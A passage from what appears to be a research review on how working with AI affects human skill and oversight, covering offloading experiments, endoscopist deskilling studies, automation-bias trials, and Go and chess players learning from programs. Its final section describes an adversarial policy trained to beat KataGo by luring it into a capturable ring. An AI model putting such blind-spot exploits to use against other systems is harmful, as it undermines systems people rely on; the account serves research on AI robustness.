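People with a higher solo share improved more by the final, unassisted part. Once the researchers accounted for this and for initial ability, the number of requests made no detectable difference. Two people who asked for the same amount of help could therefore learn different amounts, depending on how long they had tried first. This is a correlation, since people chose when to ask. The randomised comparison gave weaker evidence, because even the largest difference between its groups could be due to chance. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help.

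The finding agrees with Trattner's claim that people retain the checks they perform themselves. It also fits the British tutoring trial, where students got help only after making a mistake, and LearnLM's questions then led them to find it. With GPT Base, and with GPT-5 in Liu and colleagues' study, students could get the answer before trying anything. But Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments showed that trying first isn't always enough.

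Full solutions can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people in which worked solutions written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help. A learner who studies a worked solution can follow the reasoning because every step is shown, while someone who types "answer?" into a sidebar and copies the result has no reason to follow it.

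Withholding answers seems to prevent harm more reliably than it improves learning. Students who used GPT Tutor did about as well in the exam as those without AI, and so did the people who received feedback on their offloading. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of trials with unassisted tests, covers two experiments in which an AI gave physics students at a Chinese high school hints or other feedback on their homework for five weeks. Their exam results were 0.03 to 0.21 standard deviations better than those of students without the AI, but none of the differences was statistically significant. However, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI designed by teachers improved learning.

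The practical advice for evaluators is to make a judgment and look for errors before asking an AI. Meta's reviewers already work this way, which may help preserve their skill, but none of these experiments tested whether it does. Most of the experiments studied people learning something new or practising briefly, so they can't show whether experienced people lose a skill after months of working with AI, as researchers have reported in colonoscopy.

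### Overrating performance and learning

People who learn less with AI don't always realise it. Students in the Turkish study who had practised with GPT Base did worse in the exam but, according to Maier and colleagues, didn't recognise the decline. This is a problem for any organisation that relies on evaluators to say when they need more training.

The BCG consultants overrated GPT-4. After the tasks, Wiles and colleagues asked everyone how likely it was to solve seven problems, four of which it almost never got right. One of those four was choosing the best next move in noughts and crosses. People who hadn't used ChatGPT gave GPT-4 about a 70% chance on the four, on average. People who had used ChatGPT gave it about 77%, even though they had just spent up to three hours on tasks that ChatGPT couldn't do by itself.

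That kind of overconfidence may make people worse at checking AI work. Before the experiment, the researchers identified the consultants who most overrated GPT-4. On the statistics task, ChatGPT raised their scores by about 16 points and the others' by 25, though this difference could be chance.

Some people judged accurately what they had learned. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had worked without AI reported learning more than the AI users did, and they had in fact learned more. One BCG consultant said, "I feel that I've become a coder now", but added that they still didn't know how to code. Maier and colleagues asked people to predict their test scores just before the test and found no significant difference in accuracy between their groups. The participants knew they were about to work alone, which may have made them think harder about what they could do without help.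 It isn't clear that rewards would make others more realistic. Maier and colleagues cite a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which paying people for accurate self-assessments didn't make the assessments more accurate.

Someone else looking at the assisted scores can make the same mistake. Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle of the puzzle session to predict how they would do alone at the end. The prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects per minute for people who had asked the AI for help, or about 6% of their actual rate, and too low by 0.15 for people who hadn't. A manager who compares reviewers by their assisted scores would tend to overestimate those who rely on the AI and underestimate those who don't.

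## Doctors who work with diagnostic AI

Doctors who start using AI may have decades of practice, so they have more skill to lose than the people in those experiments. Some clinics also already record what each doctor finds. In a 2026 survey of US health workers, 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*).

### Why automation leaves people out of practice

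The worry is much older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft in which engineers had automated the routine work and left a human operator to watch the machine and take over if it failed. Bainbridge argued that operators would struggle with both tasks.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An experienced operator who has only watched the controls for years may be a beginner again, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running them by hand, and that the next generation would never have that experience.

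Watching is hard for other reasons. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the person checking those decisions has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

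This is close to the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise. She mainly argues the point, though, and doesn't measure how quickly skill fades.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, so they can be removed. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the exam. A common measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of exams in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

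Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The equipment then switched the AI on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors had it on some days but not others. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived, while doctors were getting used to it.

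The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

The share of patients in whom doctors working without AI found an adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If using AI caused the drop, they were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

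The bottom row shows that doctors using the AI found adenomas slightly less often than they had without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. A researcher who looked only at the period after the AI arrived would instead conclude that it raised detection by 2.9 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy may have exaggerated its benefit in this way, because the doctors in the unassisted group had become used to having AI help.

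### Other explanations for the drop

The adenoma detection rate isn't a measure of accuracy, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. It depends on the patients as well as the doctor:

**Adenoma detection rate = share of patients who have an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one**

Suppose doctors originally found an adenoma in 80% of the patients who had one. The original rate of 28.4% would then mean that 35.5% of patients had an adenoma. The fall to 22.4% could mean that doctors now found an adenoma in only 63% of the patients who had one, or that this figure was still 80% but only 28% of the new patients had an adenoma.

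The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it, so the net effect is unclear. Adjusting for age, sex and worrying symptoms made almost no difference to the estimated effect. However, the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from older ones, and the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.

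A more serious problem is that Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This let the clinics examine more patients who had symptoms or other medical reasons for a colonoscopy. The number of these examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and many of the additional patients came from the waiting list. If clinics had already been seeing the most urgent cases first, the patients further down the list may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors also found fewer adenomas with the AI switched on, which fits this explanation, although they could have been looking less carefully on those days too.

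Doctors may also have been rushing. Because screening was suspended, they did fewer examinations of one kind and more of another, so it's unclear whether they were busier overall. The researchers didn't have data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would help to settle this.

In the later period, the date determined whether AI was on, so doctors probably weren't choosing easier patients for the days without it. Differences between patients could still affect the comparison with the earlier period, and the study had no group of clinics that carried on without AI.

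The drop also varied between doctors and clinics. The rate fell by 2.9 percentage points among the 14 male endoscopists, which could be chance, and by 15.1 points among the five women, from 37.5% to 22.4%. By a rough calculation, those five women account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall. Its starting rate may have been high partly by luck, in which case it would probably have fallen somewhat even without AI. But luck at one clinic can't explain why the rate fell at all four.

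Even if the AI caused the whole drop, the doctors probably didn't lose much skill. After decades of working without AI, they averaged only about 39 examinations each with it during the later period, not counting the adjustment period. A change in attention seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less when AI was used to detect growths on the same screen. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully might recover much faster than one who no longer knows what to look for.

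van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offered a more favourable interpretation. They think doctors may redirect their attention from spotting growths to tasks such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. The study found no drop in advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, which is consistent with this. But doctors found so few of them, about six per 100 examinations, that a moderate drop could easily have gone unnoticed. Budzyń's team replied to this and other letters that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

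### Results from Norway and Japan

A larger study in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

The researchers counted examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp, or growth, that they judged to be 5 mm or larger. No laboratory has to confirm that the growth is an adenoma, but the count depends on doctors' estimates of size.

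| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven doctors with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six doctors with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After accounting for differences between doctors and patients, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change in the less experienced doctors' results between the first and last phases. In the unadjusted average, these doctors appear to have kept more than half of their gain, but mostly because the three who had found polyps least often at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase, so the stronger doctors counted for more. The AI therefore improved these doctors' results without teaching them anything measurable, although they were at a stage in their careers when they might have improved anyway.

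The experienced doctors are the better comparison with the Polish group. Their odds of finding a polyp after the AI phase were 0.93 times their odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian result suggests that a loss of that size is unlikely among these six doctors, though a smaller one is possible. They may also have had little opportunity to become dependent on the AI, because it didn't raise their detection rate even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some experienced doctors may have been reluctant to use it effectively.

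The timing of the tests differed too. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using AI.

Evidence from Japan makes this explanation less convincing. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies. Like the doctors in Poland, these endoscopists used AI in some examinations and not in others. In examinations without AI, those who started with an adenoma detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

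An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, overstates the result by calling it the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill endoscopists. The study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system. The doctors could also have improved over three years for other reasons, which might hide a loss caused by AI. The editorial also describes the Polish decline as worst among less experienced endoscopists, but every doctor in that study was highly experienced.

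*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The studies in Norway and Japan detected no loss, so the most likely conclusion is that a few months of AI use doesn't reliably make experienced endoscopists worse. None of the three studies compared doctors randomly chosen to use AI with doctors who never had it, so a modest loss remains possible.

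### Accountants who lost their software

Years of complete reliance may be more damaging. In 2018 the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila published a study of accountants who had used automated, non-AI software for more than a decade to track fixed assets (a company's long-lasting property). Lenharo reports that when their company stopped using the software, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* adds that they couldn't complete the work without it, which caused major problems for clients.

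This study covered one company and had no test of the accountants' skills from before the software arrived. Newer employees may never have learned some of what the accountants seemed to have forgotten. Still, the accountants' situation was closer to what Bainbridge feared than the Polish endoscopists' was. The software had done the task continuously for years, while the endoscopists still examined nearly half of their patients without AI.

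*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the case, describes how such a loss can build up. As people rely more on automation, they and their organisation become complacent. They pay less attention to what the software is doing, do less to maintain their own competence, and check its output less carefully. Each of these changes makes them rely on it more. Workers and managers may not notice the loss until the software fails or disappears. The Polish clinics could at least look for a decline, because they kept recording results from days without AI.

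### When patients gain

AI can improve patients' care whether or not it harms doctors' skills. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) compared breast cancer screening by radiologists using AI with the usual reading by two radiologists without it. Their paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reports that the AI-supported method detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual method, without causing more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this could be due to chance.

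These are the numbers that matter to a woman deciding where to be screened, but they measure what radiologists find with AI, not what they would now find alone. Radiologists might have become better at reading images alone by studying the AI's marks, or worse by waiting for them, and the combined result could be 80.5% either way. To find out, researchers would have to test radiologists without AI on one set of images before they started using it, and on a comparable set a year or two later.

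There is some reason to check whether radiologists lose skill when they work with AI. In the trial's interim results, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. This helps a lot where radiologists are scarce, but it also gives them less practice unless they use the time saved to read other images. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which people detected fewer cancers when they expected computer support.

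### Doctors trained to use chatbots

Learning how AI fails might protect doctors from relying on it too much. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Pakistani university LUMS, and his colleagues ran two randomised trials with doctors who had received such training. The 20-hour training covered what chatbots can do, how to write requests and how to evaluate the answers critically.

The first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, measured how much a chatbot helps. Fifty-eight doctors had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. All the doctors could consult the usual reference sources, and some could also consult GPT-4o. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

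Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and doctors without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points, and the two groups took about the same time. But GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it, so even after 20 hours of training, they would have scored higher by deferring to it. LUMS reports that doctors beat the AI in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and contextual details that the AI missed, but it is difficult to know which cases those are.

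The second trial tested how bad advice affects doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors worked through six cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors in the advice on three cases.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
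| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include three cases in which both groups saw unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. They therefore caught more errors than they missed, but far fewer than an overseer would want. Some may have been right only because they never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot.

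The trial had no comparison group of doctors working on the same cases without AI, so it can't show how much of the 14-point difference came from over-reliance. Even a doctor who ignored a wrong answer would have done worse than a colleague given a right one, because the colleague had more help.

Neither trial can show whether the training worked, because all the participants had taken it. Comparing the Pakistani doctors with doctors elsewhere who hadn't taken the course isn't a reliable way to find out. In an earlier US study by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic scores. The Pakistani doctors' scores rose much more, but the US doctors typically scored 74% without AI and so had less room to improve. A direct test would train half the doctors, then give them all the same cases with a mixture of right and wrong AI advice.

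The training didn't make doctors immune to bad advice, and a warning didn't protect the fact-checkers who rated Gemini's answers. Knowing that AI makes mistakes may be of limited use to someone who can't tell which answer is wrong. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in medical students who had not yet begun clinical training. AI helped most when students were weakest on their own, but they didn't reliably distinguish its helpful influence from the harmful.

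### Telling doctors which answers to doubt

A more specific warning seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of its answer to the current case, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The rating averaged the judgments of three models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

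The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, but the rating for each case is probably the more useful one, because doctors can use it to decide which cases to check more carefully. Other AI models produced that rating, so they did part of the evaluation. They may find planted errors easier to spot than natural ones, since different models often make the same mistakes, as Shi and colleagues found with Sonnet and Gemini. The gain is also in assisted accuracy, so doctors who learn to slow down at a red light may be no better at recognising a bad diagnosis when there is no red light.

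### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another proposed safeguard is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. Some doctors gave their own assessment before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's first. In both groups, the AI then compared the two assessments, pointed out disagreements and commented on each diagnosis.

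| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's assessment | 75% |
| Doctors who judged first, after seeing it | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's assessment first | 85% |

Doctors who judged the case before seeing the AI's advice didn't get better final scores than those who saw the AI first. The three-point difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. When an AI usually gives good advice, doctors can score well by seeing its advice early and following it. The trial didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, so it couldn't test the situation in which an independent first judgment should help most.

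The doctors also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. Everett and colleagues suspect the AI anchored on what the doctor had written. A clinic that wants two independent opinions would therefore have to hide the doctor's answer from the AI until both have finished.

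Doctors who judge each case before seeing the AI's answer still practise the whole diagnosis every time, and the clinic gets a continuous record of what they can do without AI. The final score doesn't measure these benefits. Everett and colleagues didn't test whether judging first preserves skill, which would take months of follow-up and another unassisted test.

### Regular work without AI

Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly propose scheduled "AI-off practice" for endoscopists, with separate records of their performance with and without AI. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists, recommend such sessions for trainees, who might otherwise learn to look for the AI's marks instead of the growths.

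None of them tested the idea, and the Polish study gives some reason for doubt. Its doctors already worked without AI in 47% of their examinations in the later period. If their decline was real, this frequent work without AI didn't prevent it. Those examinations weren't designed as training, though, and colonoscopy gives poor feedback on the most important mistakes, because doctors can learn from a laboratory whether a growth they removed was an adenoma, but nobody tells them about growths they missed.

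AI could supply some of that feedback. An endoscopist could examine a patient without AI help, and the AI could then review a recording and point out possible growths the doctor had missed, while the case is still fresh. Someone would need to check the AI's findings, since it also raises false alarms, and the patient might need a second examination if it found something important. Practising on old recordings would avoid the need for second examinations.

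Planting mistakes in the AI's advice during real work would be a worse way to keep people alert. Bainbridge warned that if engineers deliberately made a computer fail more often, operators would stop trusting it. In medicine, planted mistakes could also harm patients. They do little harm when people are evaluating chatbot answers that no customer will see.

Mori told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now." The remedies tested so far have mostly improved decisions made with AI's help. A trial of regular practice without AI would need to follow doctors for at least several months, including a comparison group that always uses AI, and then test everyone without AI on the same cases.

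## Go and chess players learning from stronger programs

Doctors who use AI during their work may lose practice, but professional Go and chess players study with programs between games and compete without them, because tournament rules forbid such help. Their games therefore show how well people can play on their own after years of learning from far stronger programs.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who surrounds more territory wins. The best professionals were stronger than any program until March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players. Similar free programs soon followed, and professionals began to train with them.

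### Grading 71 years of professional moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a free program much stronger than any person, to compare each move with the one it would have played:

**Loss from a move = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move**

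If KataGo's move would give the player a 52% chance of winning and the player's own move gives 49%, the player has lost three percentage points. Researchers can grade moves from 1955 and 2020 by the same standard, even though the players never met.

The quality of professional Go moves stayed roughly flat for 66 years, then improved after 2016–17. Professionals had teachers, books, study groups and strong rivals throughout that period, so ordinary progress is unlikely to explain the later rise. However, the study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, and a professional game usually lasts more than 200.

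There is evidence that grades like KataGo's track what wins games between people, not only how closely people play like a program. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, graded Korean professionals' moves with a different program, Leela Zero. Winners' moves lost an average of 3.43 points each, and losers' moves lost 3.88.

The same paper describes a 13-year-old professional who secretly used a program during an online tournament match in September 2020. Her average loss over her first 50 moves was 1.0 points in that match, compared with 2.4 in her other 51 matches.

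### New thinking or memorised openings

Players could have improved by memorising the programs' openings without understanding them. Shin and colleagues therefore looked for improvement in moves that copying couldn't easily explain:

- moves that differed from the program's choice
- moves 21 to 50, when many memorised openings have ended
- replies to an opponent who had departed from the program's line.

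Play had improved in all three. None of these tests fully rules out memorisation, because a player can memorise a program's second choice, some standard sequences last longer than 20 moves, and people who study with a program can prepare for likely departures. But together they make it unlikely that players only memorised openings.

The researchers also found that professionals played previously unseen moves more often after 2016, and that these moves became associated with better play. They suggest that AI encouraged players to break with tradition and explore. This is plausible, but novel moves don't prove independent thought, because the first professional to copy a program's unusual move would also count as playing something new.

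Players certainly copied the programs to some extent. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program similar to AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero. Some of the rise may come from understanding, since two strong players who understand a position will often choose the same move.

Go players seem to have learned less from AI about the middlegame than about the opening. Shin, Kim and Kim analysed 1.3 million moves from 2014 to 2020 and found that players improved mostly in moves 1 to 50, with no clear improvement in moves 51 to 140, where they lose the most. Openings resemble one another, so a lesson from one game often applies to the next, while middlegame positions rarely repeat. Evaluators may likewise find it easier to learn an AI's recurring faults than to judge an unfamiliar piece of work.

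### Seeing the reasons as well as the moves

For the first year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, professionals could study its moves but couldn't use the program to analyze them. After Leela Zero was released in October 2017, players could use tools such as Lizzie to load any position, including one from their own games, and see the program's candidate moves, its estimate of each side's chances and its predicted continuation. They could also try a move of their own and see how the program would take advantage of it.

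Professionals' play improved only slightly in the first period but clearly in the second. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people need to observe AI's reasoning as well as its actions.

To test this, they used South Korea's compulsory military service. Players in the army had little access to the programs and could enter at most about one tournament a month. Their play didn't improve after Leela Zero's release. Relative to them, players with access lost 0.28 fewer points per move in the opening, a statistically significant difference. Between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release, the difference was only 0.08, which could be due to chance.

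Players who did military service in 2015, before AlphaGo, showed no detectable decline in move quality. This suggests that service itself didn't hold players back, and makes access to AI the most likely cause of the improvement. It is less certain that players improved because they could see the AI's reasoning. A rough calculation suggests the difference between 0.28 and 0.08 could be due to chance, and players also had more time to learn in the second period. The new tools also let players practise on any position and get immediate feedback on their mistakes, and that feedback could have produced much of the gain.

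### Which players gained

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which Go players' decisions improved by about two percentage points within two years of a free program's release. In that study, the improvement was considerably larger for younger players, who may have had more time to study with the programs or been more willing to give up old habits.

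Evidence from chess is less encouraging. Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, to grade 11.6 million moves played from 1985 to 2021 by the top 20 players, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65. The top players improved fairly steadily as programs became stronger, but there was no clear jump when programs based on neural networks arrived in the late 2010s. Only the juniors had a period of sharp improvement, in the late 1990s, when personal computers and the internet were spreading.

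Chess players had less left to discover by then, because ordinary chess programs had already surpassed the best human players in the 2000s. In Go, AlphaGo's arrival was much more sudden. The chess analysis also leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which professionals largely know in advance, so it would miss some of the benefit of better opening preparation.

A chess program doesn't have to be superhuman to help most players. Bilalić and colleagues also cite a study by Gaessler and Piezunka, which found that West German players with access to chess computers in the 1980s improved more than Soviet players without them. Those early machines were too weak to help elite players much. The two countries differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that a program can help anyone it reliably beats.

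### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Players who study a program's games usually interpret them through ideas they already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that people don't have and teach those ideas to people, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

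AlphaZero's neural network represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a set of weights on those numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They found and selected concepts as follows:

1. They chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was ahead by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess players, so these positions were likely to involve ideas AlphaZero had learned late.
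2. For each position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and several that it had considered and judged worse.
3. They searched for the simplest set of weights that gave the preferred continuation at least as high a score as the worse ones at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the comparison.
4. They tested whether the concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of concepts.
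5. They tested whether the concept was new. They kept it only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its weights more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both filters. In mathematical form, the third step is:

**Find the smallest *v* such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step**

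Here *v* is the set of weights, *z*⁺ is the network's representation of a position in the preferred continuation, and *z*⁻ is its representation of the corresponding position in a worse one. The size of *v* is the sum of its weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small makes most of the weights zero, which removes information irrelevant to the concept.

The researchers then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four per concept. They next saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers didn't name or explain the concepts, so the grandmasters had to work out from the examples what the positions had in common.

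In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for two less valuable pieces, a sacrifice that works only because the pawn move had weakened the king. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on the concept and two of the four new ones.

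| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before teaching | New puzzles solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but with results this varied, the usual calculation gives at least 0.3. The gain may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported standard error implies.

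The human experiment also had no control group. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared training on a concept with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They didn't make this comparison with the grandmasters, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely for players who already search for unusual ideas. Chance differences in puzzle difficulty could also have affected the scores.

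The study shows that the best players may be able to learn something from a few dozen well-chosen examples without any explanation in words. It doesn't show whether they remembered the concepts a month later or won more games. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the test measured how well grandmasters predicted the program rather than whether they could catch its mistakes.

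### Whether players are keeping pace

Human players have improved, but the best programs remain far ahead. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how many points the weaker one will score per game, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half:

**Expected score of the weaker player = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))**

Bilalić and colleagues give Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human chess player, a rating of 2,851 and Stockfish more than 3,550. Under the standard rating formula, a 700-point gap means Carlsen should score about 1.7 out of 100 games, mostly from draws. Bilalić and colleagues estimate he would need about 1,000 games to win one. In Go, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no person has exceeded 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the same formula, the best human would win about one game in 1,600.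 These are rough estimates, because programs get ratings that high mainly by playing other programs.

The gap between chess programs and people has grown even as people have improved. In 2006 the best program available to the public reached a rating of 2,872, the same rating that Carlsen had in 2013 and 2019. The best program's rating has since risen by almost 700 points, while the top human rating is about the same. Human ratings mostly compare people with one another, so they may not show improvement shared by everyone, but nothing suggests that people have nearly matched the programs' progress.

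Professional Go players have also become more willing to enter positions they struggle to handle. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo to estimate "strategic tension", which is how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension rose toward the level in games between strong programs.

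The rise began around 2008, well before AlphaGo, so AI can't easily explain all of it. Beginners' games have even more tension because of their many disorganised fights, so high tension isn't a sign of skill. When the outcome of a game was still open, professionals' error rates rose steadily through the late middlegame, while programs' error rates seemed to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that people have learned to play more complex positions, though handling them remains harder for people than for programs.

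This gap matters because judging a program's best move can require knowledge the judge doesn't have. In its second game against Lee, AlphaGo surprised him and the commentators with move 37. The program had estimated the chance of a person playing it at one in 10,000. Someone judging it by the professional wisdom of the time would have had good reason to mark it down. Players today usually check such a move with another program, so their confidence in the result depends largely on that program.

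### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A person may still be able to find a particular fault in a system that is much stronger overall. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to defeat KataGo without teaching it to play Go well. The program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned which of its own moves led to wins. It could also look up what KataGo's network would do in any position, but couldn't see the network's internal workings.

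The first attack got KataGo to end the game too early. After the researchers blocked it, the training produced a stranger attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the best human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million possibilities per move. But the attacker lost to human amateurs, because it was good only at exploiting this one weakness.

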